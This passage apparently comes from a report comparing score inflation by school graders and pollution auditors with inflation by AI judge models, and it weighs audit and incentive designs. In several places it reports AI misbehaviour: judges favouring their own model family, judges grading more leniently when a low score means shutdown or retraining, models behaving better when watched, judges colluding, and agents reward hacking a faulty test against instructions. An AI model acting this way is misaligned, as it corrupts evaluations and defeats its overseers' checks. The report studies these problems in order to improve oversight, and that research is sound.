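A slower audit compares gains on a high-stakes test with gains on another test of the same subject that has no consequences for the school. Nobody has much reason to inflate scores on the second test, so real learning should raise scores on both. Jacob and Levitt cite research by Klein and colleagues on Texas and by Jacob on Chicago, which found that much of the gain on high-stakes tests did not carry over to other tests that seemed to measure the same skills.

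Such a gap doesn't prove that anyone inflated scores. Suppose a mathematics syllabus has 20 topics and the high-stakes test always covers the same 8. Teachers concentrate on those 8, and students go from answering 50% of the questions on them correctly to 80%, while they stay at 50% on the other 12. The high-stakes score rises by 30 points. On a test of all 20 topics, the score rises only to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62, a gain of 12 points. Students earned every mark on both tests, but a school authority would be wrong to read the 30 points as a gain in mathematics as a whole. It would have made the same mistake if it had read scores that way in the Kenyan schools that coached students for one kind of exam.

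The two kinds of audit are more informative together. Suppose a class gains 25 points on the official test, 15 on a new version of the same test under outside supervision, and 8 on a different test. The 10 points that disappear on the supervised version probably come from altered answers, help during the test or questions that leaked in advance. The next 7 points appear only on this kind of test, so they most likely come from narrow teaching. The last 8 seem to come from more general learning. Students may also try less hard on the audit tests, which could explain part of either drop, so the calculation also needs honest classes for comparison.

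Developers can make a similar comparison with a benchmark that was not used in training. The AI company Anthropic built AI agents that repeatedly tried training methods to raise a model's scores on safety benchmarks. It then checked the gains by testing the model on a benchmark the agents had not used and by auditing the model's behaviour. If a gain appears only on the benchmark that guided the training, the model may have exploited the grader or learned something real but narrow. The developer has to read some of the answers to find out which.

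### Grading a judge model's work again

To audit a judge model, a developer needs gold labels, which are verdicts reliable enough to serve as the standard. A program can produce these labels for work with a checkable answer, such as code that must pass certain tests. Otherwise people have to grade the work, and they usually grade only a sample.

*SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for six scientific fields, shows how developers can choose a judge this way. It collected 1,200 answers from six models and labelled them by hand as safe, unsafe or unsure. It then used the labels to compare candidate judges, from a simple search for certain phrases to a language model with a purpose-written prompt. To make sure both safe and unsafe answers were well represented, it drew equal numbers that LlamaGuard, one of the candidates, had called safe and unsafe.

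Checking equal numbers of passes and fails is useful for comparing judges, but it gives a misleading estimate of how much a judge inflates scores in ordinary use. Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 answers, and people who check 100 passes and 100 fails find that 10 of the passes and 20 of the fails were wrong. The error rate in the sample is 15%, but in the full set it is (0.10 × 900 + 0.20 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 11%. The judge wrongly passed about 90 answers and wrongly failed about 20, so its pass rate is 7 percentage points too high. Someone who checked only the fails would find the 20 answers marked too harshly and conclude that the judge was too strict. New York's practice of re-marking only scripts below the pass mark makes the same mistake.

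Overall accuracy can also hide extreme leniency. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, with expert verdicts as the standard. Llama-3.3-70B classified every sound proposal correctly but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. If 90% of proposals were sound, its accuracy would be about 90.5%, even though it approves nearly everything. A stricter prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it classified correctly to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%, so its accuracy in the same mix would fall to 72.5%. An audit should therefore report error rates for good and bad work separately, and its sample should include enough bad work to measure the error rate on it.

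If bad work is rare, the developer can make some by putting a known fault, such as a wrong dose or a missing safety warning, into good answers and mixing them in with the judge's ordinary work. The share of these answers that the judge passes directly measures its leniency, because all of them should fail. Giving the judge both versions of the same answer is even more precise, because they differ only in the fault. If the standard takes off three points for the fault and the judge takes off only half a point, the judge has inflated the faulty version's score by two and a half points.

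Engineers can also test for favouritism by planting the same mistake in answers from several models and checking whether the judge excuses it more often for some models than for others. But they can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and a judge that catches every wrong dose may still overrate answers written in a confident tone. A capable judge may also recognise a planted mistake as a test and grade that one answer more strictly.

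### How many items to grade again

The size of the sample depends on how small an inflation the principal wants to detect and how much the two graders differ by chance. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and people score some of the same answers. For each answer, the developer subtracts the human score from the judge's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10, and the developer wants to detect an average inflation of 2 points, the sample needs about

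n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 ÷ 2)² = 14² = 196 answers.

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which will find a difference by mistake only 5% of the time if there is no inflation. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting true inflation of 2 points. With 196 answers, the average difference has a standard error of 10 ÷ √196 ≈ 0.71, so the test detects inflation if the average is above 1.96 × 0.71 ≈ 1.4. If the true average is 2, about four in five samples will have an average above 1.4.

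Detecting an inflation of 1 point instead of 2 takes four times as many answers, or 784. Clearer marking instructions can save a lot of work by making the differences vary less. If the differences had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, detecting 2 points would take only 49 answers. To find out whether a judge inflates one model's scores by 2 points more than another's, the developer needs about 392 answers from each model, because chance affects both averages. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Ten answers to the same question provide less information than answers to ten different questions, just as 30 students in one class provide less evidence about a city's teachers than 30 students in different classes.

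An average also doesn't show where the inflation is. If a judge adds 40 points to one answer in 20 and scores the rest correctly, the average inflation is again 2 points. A random sample of 196 would include about 10 of the inflated answers, which is enough to reveal the problem. To find most of the others, the developer needs a targeted search like Chicago's, along with a random group to show how large the differences usually are.

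### A second judge may make the same mistakes

Human grading is expensive, so developers often use another judge model for the audit. A judge from a different family avoids some of the self-preference and family preference that researchers have measured, but it may not be independent, since its training was probably similar. If both judges overrate a confident style by 5 points, their scores will agree and their average will be 5 points too high.

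Averaging more judges removes only the errors that they don't share. If the variance of a judge's error is S for the part that all judges have in common and U for the part that is its own, the error variance for a panel of n judges is

S + U/n.

With S = 4 and U = 12, one judge has an error variance of 16. Three judges reduce it to 8 and twelve reduce it to 5, but no number of judges can bring it below 4.

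*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges have in common with each other and with people. One data set contains 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer, as did five judge models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4. The table shows the average correlation between two sets of ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

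| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented claims) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, a judge and a person agree much less than two judges or two people do. If judges and people were all measuring the same quality imperfectly, all three kinds of pair should agree about equally well. The judges share a standard that only partly matches the one people use.

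A common statistical correction shows roughly how far apart the two standards are. It divides the correlation between a judge and a person by √(judge–judge correlation × person–person correlation), which removes the effect of each rater's random errors. For acceptable language, this gives 0.21 ÷ √(0.36 × 0.36) ≈ 0.58, so even the average scores of a huge panel of judges and a huge panel of people would correlate only at about that level. The figure is about 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for checkable requirements, so a second judge is a much better substitute for a person when the task has clear requirements.

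Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge with individual people rather than with the average of three people's ratings, which contains less random error and so makes a judge seem better than it should. For checkable requirements, using the average would alone have raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.52 and made the judges look better than people. In a second data set of health advice, judges also agreed with each other far more than with people about which of two answers was better. Training judges on human ratings made them use more of the scale, but hardly brought their rankings closer to people's.

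The gap for hallucinations may partly reflect human mistakes. A human rater who doesn't look up the facts may miss an invented claim that a judge model recognises, and the judge would then seem to disagree with the standard.

Correlations also don't detect a uniform error. If a judge gives every answer 10 points more than people do, the correlation between their scores is still 1. To detect inflation, a developer also has to compare the level of the scores, and the second judge's level is a useful standard only if people have checked it on some of the same kind of work.

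### When the standard is expert opinion

For some work, the only gold label is expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal had four graders, who scored it independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

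Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same research question, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, but only 49% across all the revised preferences.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. Another estimate, from the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, is 83%.

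With labels like these, even a perfect judge would not score 100%. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and every researcher finds it with probability g, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

g² + (1 − g)² = 0.77,

which gives g ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match the labels about 87% of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge that matches 60% of them is right about 64% of the time.

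The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and a model that only guesses would score 60% or more about 3% of the time. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is roughly 40%. But Fable 5's score improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and it improved similarly when the model scored proposals one at a time, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. A test would need about 194 pairs, about twice as many as TASTE has, to reliably distinguish a judge that scores 60% from one that guesses.

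Doing well on general tests of AI agents did not help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on those tests but scored near chance here. The lowest score of any model, about 41%, could also be the result of guessing. A score reliably below chance would mean that the model's choices consistently favored something the researchers dislike, and the developer could beat a coin toss by reversing those choices.

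Some of the models' mistakes have little to do with research judgment. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

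The labels have weaknesses too. The researchers had 150 minutes for 15 proposals, or about 10 minutes each including discussion, and a LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The ten researchers also came from two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre. They may agree partly because they have similar ideas about which research is promising, just as judge models can agree because they share a blind spot.

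A low score on such a test can therefore mean either that a model has poor judgment or that its judgment differs from that of ten people. Only later results can show which. In *TasteVal* (2026), where a measurable outcome determines which research decision was right, the best model beat the human experts. However, *TasteVal* covers only experiments with measurable results, and much of the safety research in *TASTE* concerns risks from future systems, for which no such results exist yet.

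## Choosing who grades and what the grader is paid for

Regrading work reveals inflation only after it has happened. Choosing graders who have no reason to be generous, or changing what graders earn for a high mark, may prevent it. Italy, Romania, Indonesia and India have changed who controls school tests and how. The best trial of grader pay comes from pollution audits.

### Outside monitors in Italy

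Italian primary schools give national tests in Italian and mathematics that have almost no formal consequences. Teachers supervise the tests, grade the open questions and copy every student's answers by hand onto machine-readable forms. They do the copying after school for no extra pay. The testing agency sends outside monitors to about a fifth of schools, chosen at random. The monitors are retired teachers and principals who have not worked in that town or school for at least two years.

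Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2012), in *When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, studied the tests of 2009–10, when monitors watched about 2,000 classes in each of two grades and transcribed the students' answers themselves. The share of correct answers in these classes was 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower than in classes at schools without a monitor, depending on the grade and subject. Nervousness about having a stranger in the room does not seem to explain the gap, since fifth-graders in monitored classes reported no more anxiety than others, and if anything felt calmer. Scores also varied more within monitored classes, and the drop was largest among the weakest students. Both results would be expected if students had stopped receiving the same answers from a teacher or a neighbour.

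Other classes in the monitored schools also scored about one point lower than classes in schools with no monitor. This part of the estimate is less reliable because it assumes that the agency chose classes at random within each school. Angrist, Battistin and Vuri (2016), in *In a Small Moment*, found that monitors were much more likely to go to large classes. They therefore compared whole schools with and without monitors, since the agency had chosen the monitored schools at random. Nationally, monitoring lowered scores by 0.08 standard deviations in Italian and 0.11 in mathematics. In the south, it lowered them by 0.13 in Italian and 0.18 in mathematics. It also reduced the share of classes with manipulated scores by about 3 percentage points nationally and about twice that in the south, where roughly 14% of scores looked manipulated.

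Researchers have offered two explanations for why teachers inflated scores that affected nobody's pay or school career. Bertoni and colleagues point to the school's reputation, since principals could publish the results. Angrist and colleagues think that teachers mainly wanted to avoid work. In the manipulated classes, nearly all the reported answers were correct, on easy and hard questions alike. A teacher who wanted a better average without attracting attention would have corrected only some of the hard ones. Teachers also did not focus their manipulation on questions that took longer to grade. They seem to have dishonestly filled in whole forms without reading the students' answers, and the high scores were largely a by-product.

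Larger classes had less manipulation, even though they required more copying. In the south, ten extra students lowered the manipulation rate by 4 to 6 percentage points. Angrist and colleagues suggest that several teachers usually share the copying for a large class, and that few people want their colleagues to see them cheat. Manipulation also explained the entire achievement gain that earlier readers of the data had attributed to small classes in the south. A ministry that trusted the scores might have paid for smaller classes that taught children nothing extra.

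In this case, the left side of the inequality from the first part of this report must also include the effort a grader saves. Removing a bonus does not remove this incentive. A judge model can similarly learn to skip work if its training penalises long reasoning or slow replies. A developer can reduce the incentive by having a program collect the evidence and by rewarding only verdicts based on it, as in the training method for agents that check each other's work.

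Bertoni and colleagues consider it unfeasible to put a monitor in every class, and suggest correcting the scores of unmonitored schools by the average effect. That would improve regional averages but not individual scores. If one class in seven inflates its score by 28 points, the average inflation is 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from every class's score leaves the inflated score 24 points too high and makes the other six 4 points too low. The same problem arises if a developer measures a judge's average leniency on a sample and subtracts it from all the scores.

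### Cameras and penalties in Romania

In Romania, the school-leaving exam, the Baccalaureate, largely determines who can go to university. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut report in *Fighting Corruption in Education* that students commonly paid into a collective fund before the exam, and the supervisors who received the money let the whole room cheat. Richer students could also pay examiners privately to raise a mark or replace an exam script.

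After a scandal in 2010, the government threatened corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and barred students caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. It also urged counties to install cameras in exam centres. In 2011, 25 of the 42 counties did so, and the rest followed in 2012, when cameras became compulsory. Borcan and colleagues used this difference in timing to estimate the effect of the cameras beyond that of the threats. Cameras lowered the chance of passing by 9.5 percentage points and the overall score by 0.31 standard deviations.

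The threats seem to have had their own effect, because results also dropped sharply in 2011 in counties without cameras. Students had probably not become weaker, since their results did not fall in an oral exam that covered the same material but no longer counted towards the final mark. The national pass rate fell from 81% in 2009 to 48% in 2011, but a change in the exam's structure had already lowered it to 69% in 2010, so the total drop overstates the campaign's effect. Counties chose when to install cameras, and those that waited were poorer on average, so comparing counties with and without cameras gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial would.

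Neighbouring Moldova introduced the two measures one after the other. After it threatened punishment in 2012, the pass rate fell only from over 90% to 88.3%. The rate then fell to 68.3% in 2013, when Moldova introduced cameras. In the inequality, a large penalty has little effect if q, the chance of being caught, stays near zero. Moldova's threats may also have been less believable than Romania's, because Romania had just put many teachers on trial.

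Cameras lowered the pass rate of poor students by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for other students, and a gap remained between poor and other students with similar marks in middle school. Borcan and colleagues' main explanation is that the collective fund had helped everyone in the room, including those who could not afford to contribute. Cameras ended this help but could not record a private payment to an examiner. They also lowered the share of poor students among successful applicants to one elite university by 2.4 percentage points.

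Some of this loss was an advantage that poor students had gained through cheating, and their scores without cheating showed how far behind they were. But Borcan and colleagues could not rule out that richer students could still buy marks, in which case the reform also made the competition less fair in one respect. The remedy would be to monitor the marking as well as the exam room.

A developer who records the messages between a judge model and the model it grades is in a similar position. The log may deter the models from openly agreeing to inflate scores, but it may not show a change to the file that stores them. Before relying on the log, the developer should trace each score from the first answer to the final report and check who can alter it at each step. A more capable model may find an unmonitored step that a weaker one misses, so partial monitoring could distort their ranking.

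### Computer-based tests in Indonesia and India

Indonesia already had outside supervisors for the national exam at the end of junior secondary school. Teachers could not supervise their own students, and district governments assigned teachers from other schools at random. The education ministry had also increased the number of different test booklets in each room from 2 to 20. Even so, when the ministry checked the 2015 answers for suspicious patterns, it flagged a third of schools.

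Indonesia's supervisors were less independent than Italy's retired teachers. They worked in the same district as the students, and the district government wanted high scores for prestige. A strict supervisor might also have worried that a colleague would be just as strict with their own school. The ministry sent each district its schools' "integrity index", a measure of how honest their answers looked, but didn't penalize low values. Moldova, by contrast, had tried punishment with little monitoring. Most Indonesian schools' index values hardly changed the following year.

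Computer-based tests removed most of the opportunities to cheat. Each student received a different selection from a bank of 30,000 questions per subject, so a leaked answer key was useless. The program graded the answers immediately and sent them to the ministry in encrypted form, so teachers had no answers to correct. By 2019, 78% of junior secondary schools had switched.

*Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) compared schools that switched to computer-based exams with schools that still used paper. The average score fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation, in the first year. Unfamiliarity with computers explains a little of this. In a subset of schools with enough data, the predicted average fall was 6.6 points. The estimated fall would have been 5.8 points if every school had already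 had a computer lab, and 3.4 if every school's answers had looked honest in 2015. Cheating therefore accounted for about four times as much of the fall as a lack of computers did (3.2 points against 0.8). Scores also fell in schools with honest-looking answers, perhaps because the ministry's method had missed some cheating there.

The new system cut the annual cost of the exams from about $9.2 million to $2.4 million, mostly because the government no longer had to print and distribute them. These figures exclude the initial spending on computers, internet connections and servers. Berkhout and colleagues found no evidence that students learned more in the three years after the switch. Honest scores help schools and employers select applicants, but they do not improve teaching by themselves.

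*Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020) tested a similar idea in over 2,400 schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial's registration, *Using tablet-based testing to reduce cheating in large-scale student assessments* (Singh, 2020), describes the design. In two-thirds of the schools, students took the test on tablets that a visiting official brought. In the others, they took it on paper, and examiners graded the scripts centrally. Some students then sat another paper test under outside supervision, and their scores on it served as the audit scores.

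Singh found that the paper tests greatly exaggerated achievement in both government and private schools, whereas the tablet tests showed no sign of inflation. The paper scores were too high even though examiners graded the papers centrally. Central marking ended the inflation in New York because teachers there raised scores after the exam, but it cannot help if a teacher gives students the answers during the test. The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the tablets, because the visiting official may also have deterred cheating.

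Results from another state suggest that outside grading can still reduce the problem. In another paper called *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh and Berg (2024) retested students in Madhya Pradesh on the same questions they had answered in the official tests. The official data showed about twice as much achievement as the retest. Within the same schools, the gap was smaller in grade levels that had several test booklets and outside grading.

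AI tests already run on computers, but developers can still borrow the large question bank and automatic grading from Indonesia's exam. Giving agents different questions makes the notes they leave for each other less useful. Automatic grading removes the judge's discretion, but it works only when a program can recognise a correct answer. Indonesia could automate its grading because all the questions were multiple-choice. For an essay or medical advice, the developer still has to choose a judge.

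### Auditors who no longer depend on the factory

Most graders in these schools were not paid for giving high marks. But in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an honest auditor risked losing clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement with almost 500 factories.

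Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, much as New York's exam scores clustered just above the pass mark. Independent measurements were often higher. In the trial, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

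Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest only under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more scrupulous people.

The trial changed several things together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Central payment cuts the link between the auditor's income and the factory's result, which brings *a* in the inequality close to zero. Tirole expected the prospect of repeat business to make hidden favours easier, and random assignment removes that prospect. Repeated measurements raise *q*, and pay for accuracy makes each false report cost the auditor money. A developer who copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

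A company that chooses and pays an outside firm to evaluate its AI models is in the factory's position, and nearly the same changes could apply. For judge models, the developer can assign judges at random and reward them for matching human grades on a sample of answers. Suppose people regrade 5% of the answers, and a judge still gains 1 for each undeserved point it awards. To deter inflation, the penalty for each undeserved point they find must exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Such large, rare penalties can make training erratic.

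Giving the judge no reward for the other 95% is simpler. The judge then gains nothing from leniency, and the penalty can be small. This works only if the judge cannot tell which answers people will check and the checkers are accurate. If the checkers also favor confident answers, the reward will teach the judge to grade those answers even more generously.

### Paying teachers by rank

A school authority may want to reward teachers for results without having to decide what counts as a good score. Barlevy and Neal proposed a way to do this in *Pay for Percentile* (2012). They compare each student with students elsewhere who started the year at the same level. If the student finishes ahead of 60% of them, the student's percentile is 0.6. A teacher with n students receives

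bonus = B × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n,

where B is the largest possible bonus and each p is a student's percentile. If B is $5,000 and the average percentile is 0.55, the teacher earns $2,750.

Weak students count as much as strong ones, because they compete only with others who started at their level. The authority needs only the order of the scores, so this year's test doesn't have to be comparable with last year's. The authority can use new questions and formats every year, which makes coaching for old papers less useful. A scheme like this would have given Kenya's teachers less reason to teach their students how to handle one kind of exam.

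However, ranking students does not protect against lenient grading, so the scheme works only if someone outside the competition does the marking. Suppose teachers mark their own students and one of them adds 3 points to every script. If this lifts each student past another 10% of their comparison group, that teacher's average percentile rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and their bonus rises by $500. Once every teacher does the same, the ranks return to where they started and nobody gains, but a teacher who goes back to honest marking loses $500. The total paid in bonuses stays the same throughout, because the average percentile over all students is always about one half, so the authority would see no sign of the inflation in its accounts.

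AI training that scores each answer against other answers to the same task has a similar weakness, because a judge that favors one answer's style decides which answer wins. Ranking could be more useful for rewarding the judges, if the developer ranks them by how closely their scores match careful human grades. This would reward judges for accuracy and give them no incentive to inflate scores.

### Panels without relatives

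Judge models tend to favour models from their own family, so a developer can remove judges that share a family with the model being graded. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system in which a pool of models writes new test questions, answers them and scores the answers. For each model it grades, the system can drop every judge from the same company. Doing so changed none of the rankings, and no model's score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

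The exclusion may still be necessary. The closest two of the three models in Apartsin and Aperstein's main test were about 0.04 apart, too far for such small changes to reverse their order, but the top two in their clinical test were only 0.009 apart. Averaging a panel's scores also reduces the effect of favouritism, since a judge that adds 0.04 to a relative's score raises the average of three judges by only about 0.013. Excluding relatives could matter more when models score close together and judges favour their own family as strongly as Awuni and colleagues measured.

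Excluding relatives can create a new bias, because each model then gets a different panel. Suppose three judges who differ only in strictness grade three equally good answers. Judge A gives every answer 5, judge B gives 6 and judge C gives 7.

| Graded model | Remaining judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| From A's family | B and C | 6.5 |
| From B's family | A and C | 6.0 |
| From C's family | A and B | 5.5 |

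The model related to the strictest judge wins, even though no judge has favoured any model. A developer can avoid this by first adjusting for each judge's usual strictness. An even better option is to choose judges from model families that are not in the contest, so that every competitor faces the same judges. That may be hard when the strongest judges are also the models the developer wants to compare.

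### Hiding the author and the consequences

Examiners cannot knowingly favour a friend if they don't know whose work they are marking. But marks were still sold in Romania, where examiners saw no names on the scripts until after marking. Teachers and principals acted as go-betweens, and a paid examiner presumably had some way to find the right script.

Judge models can recognise familiar work without being told who wrote it. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers just as much when they saw no names, probably because their own style is familiar to them. Hiding the author therefore means hiding the style too. The developer can have another model rewrite all the answers in the same way, which reduced self-preference in Chen and colleagues' tests. However, the rewriting model may correct mistakes or introduce new ones, so someone should compare a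 sample with the originals. Rewriting is also unsuitable when style is part of the grade.

Hiding the consequences from the judge is easier. A judge grading a single answer doesn't need to know whether a low score will lead to retraining, shutdown or release, and in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, such information made judges more lenient on some tests. The developer can leave it out of the prompt, just as a school authority can keep the pass mark secret. An agent acting as judge may still find out what depends on its verdict if it can read company files, so the developer should also restrict its access to them.

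### Paying judges to agree with each other

When nobody knows the right score, a developer may be tempted to reward judges for agreeing. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose such a system for people or organisations that run benchmarks and report the results. Each evaluator locks in a score before seeing the others, which prevents simple copying. The system then divides 100 tokens according to how close each score, s, is to the median, M:

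weight = exp(−(s − M)² / 2σ²).

The tolerance σ grows with the typical distance from the median, so evaluators lose less for a given error when honest scores vary a lot.

The payment rule penalizes an evaluator who inflates alone, but if a majority inflates together, it penalizes the honest evaluators instead. If four evaluators report 70, 71, 72 and 73 and a fifth reports 81, the median is 72 and the fifth evaluator's share is practically zero. But if three of the five agree beforehand to inflate, the reports might be 70, 72, 79, 80 and 81. The median is then 79, and σ, set to the median distance from it, is 2. The three who inflated share almost all of the 100 tokens, and the two honest evaluators get about 0.1 between them.

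Yang and colleagues simulated the effect on a ranking. They took 100 real benchmark scores for the model InternLM-3-8B, replaced some of them with the same inflated score, removed outliers and averaged the rest. When 10% of the scores were false, the average rose from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.46. When 50% were false, the outlier filter kept all 50 false scores and only 10 real ones, so 83% of the remaining scores were false. The confidence interval narrowed even as the average became less accurate.

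The simulation shows how scores change after evaluators coordinate, but not how often they would coordinate to earn the tokens. Judge models might not even need to coordinate. Mukherjee and colleagues found that these models share standards that people only partly accept, so the median may already be wrong, in which case a judge that avoids the common error loses money.

CoEval uses agreement more gently, giving more weight to judges that tend to agree with the rest. This works well against random errors. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four competent ones, the weighted scores stayed as accurate as before, while the accuracy of a simple average fell by about a third. The method failed when they added five judges that all made the same error. These judges outnumbered the competent ones and received all the weight, which reversed the ranking.

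Agreement between judges helps identify faulty ones, but it is a poor basis for rewarding them. Auditors in Gujarat earned more when their measurements matched a repeat measurement by someone with no stake in the result. A developer can use agreement to spot careless judges cheaply, then decide rewards using human grades on a random sample.

### Deposits

A penalty works only if the grader has something to lose. An evaluator who works under a temporary name can inflate scores, collect the payment and return under another name. A deposit that the evaluator forfeits if caught makes the penalty credible. Yang and colleagues require a deposit mainly to make it expensive for one person to pose as many evaluators. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee accurate reports.

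The worse the principal is at detecting inflation, the larger the deposit must be. Suppose an inflated report earns an evaluator 10 more than an honest one, every flag costs the whole deposit, and the monitor again catches 25% of inflated reports and flags 1% of honest ones. The deposit must then be above 10 ÷ 0.24, or about 42, for an evaluator to earn more by being honest. At that deposit, an honest evaluator loses an average of 0.42 per report and will want that much extra in fees. If the monitor caught only 5% of inflated reports, the deposit would have to be above 250, and the honest evaluator would lose an average of 2.50 per report.

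Large deposits also keep out small evaluators, who may be the most independent, and give the principal a reason to flag evaluators falsely if it keeps the forfeited money. Someone other than the principal should therefore review each flag. The company that operates an AI judge would have to pay the deposit, since a model owns nothing to lose. The deposit gives the company a reason to choose and train honest judges, but it affects the model's behaviour only through what the company does.

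### Making one agent responsible

In Italy, manipulation seems to have been less common when several teachers shared the work. Srinivasan and colleagues found the opposite for AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026). On software and consulting tasks, teams of agents acted less safely than single agents, largely because responsibility was spread among them. The agents checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

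A second grader is useful when it can see what the first one does, but each check may still need one agent responsible for it. In a team of agents that reviews its own work, the developer could name one agent that must open the evidence before the team approves anything, and compare its verdicts with people's grades on a sample of the work. If that agent also earned points for approvals, it might become as lenient as the other agents.

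### The designs compared

| Design | Evidence from schools and audits | Evidence from AI | Condition for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitors | Correct answers fell by 3.6 to 5.4 points in Italy | Some models inflate less when they believe people are watching | The monitor has no stake, and the model cannot tell which cases it checks |
| Recording and penalties | Cameras cut Romanian pass rates by 9.5 points, and by more for poor students | Monitors of agents' messages miss many cases | The record covers every step at which a score can change |
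| Different questions and automatic grading | Scores fell by 0.5 standard deviations in Indonesia; tablet tests in India showed no inflation | Program checks work well for code and other checkable tasks | A program can recognise a good answer |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeated measurements | False reports of compliance fell by 80% in Gujarat | No direct test | Accurate checks on a sample that the judge cannot predict |
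| Pay by rank | Theory; it fails if teachers mark their own students | Training already compares answers to the same task | The judge is outside the contest |
| No judges from the same family | Marking by teachers from other schools ended inflation in New York | No ranking changed in CoEval, but the gaps were mostly large | All competitors face equally strict judges |
| Hidden author and consequences | Romanian examiners sold marks despite anonymous scripts | Hiding names hardly helps; hiding consequences may | The developer also disguises style and restricts other sources of information |
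| Pay for agreement | No direct test | 10% false reports reversed a ranking in a simulation | Most judges are honest and their errors are unrelated |
| Deposits | No direct test | Proposed for evaluators, with no test of whether they deter inflation | Reliable detection and an owner who can pay |
| One responsible agent | Italian teachers seem to have cheated less in teams | Only a conjecture that agents may leave a shared check to one another | The responsible agent gains nothing from approving work |

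## How inflation spreads, persists and is stopped

Score inflation is easier to prevent than to reverse if people learn it from one another. The three main US military academies have an honour code that forbids cheating, and a student who breaks it can be expelled. In *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008) used anonymous surveys of 2,060 graduates from the classes of 1959 to 2002 to estimate how much students there influenced each other's cheating. About 17% admitted to cheating at the academy, and 53% to cheating in high school.

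Students in the same year may cheat at similar rates only because they took the same hard courses. To separate peer influence from this effect, Carrell and colleagues looked at cheating in high school, before the students met. Students were more likely to cheat at the academy if more of their peers had cheated in high school, whether or not they had done so themselves. From this, Carrell and colleagues estimate that each additional student who cheats leads another 0.61 to 0.75 students to cheat.

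The new cheats influence others in turn. If each one leads to c more, a single cheat eventually produces

1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c)

cheats in total, including the first. That is about 2.6 for the lower estimate and 3.9 for the higher one. Carrell and colleagues put the multiplier at about three and treat it as an upper limit, because it assumes that the process runs to its end. In Italian schools, Lucifora and Tonello (2015), in *Cheating and social interactions*, used a randomised experiment to estimate a multiplier of about two. Most of that cheating happened where teachers relaxed their supervision.

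Cheating could spread because the authorities can't pursue everyone, which makes each cheat safer, or because students come to see it as normal. Carrell and colleagues favour the second explanation. At the two academies with less cheating, students who knew of a case were more likely to report it and less likely to tolerate it than at the third. But the comparison covers only three academies, and frequent cheating may make students more tolerant. The survey also relied on graduates' memories, some decades old. Either process could have contributed to the rise in copying over three years in Mexico.

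### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

AI agents can pick up cheating from a single example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat, against instructions, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so the cheating agents exploited a flaw in the grader without colluding with it.

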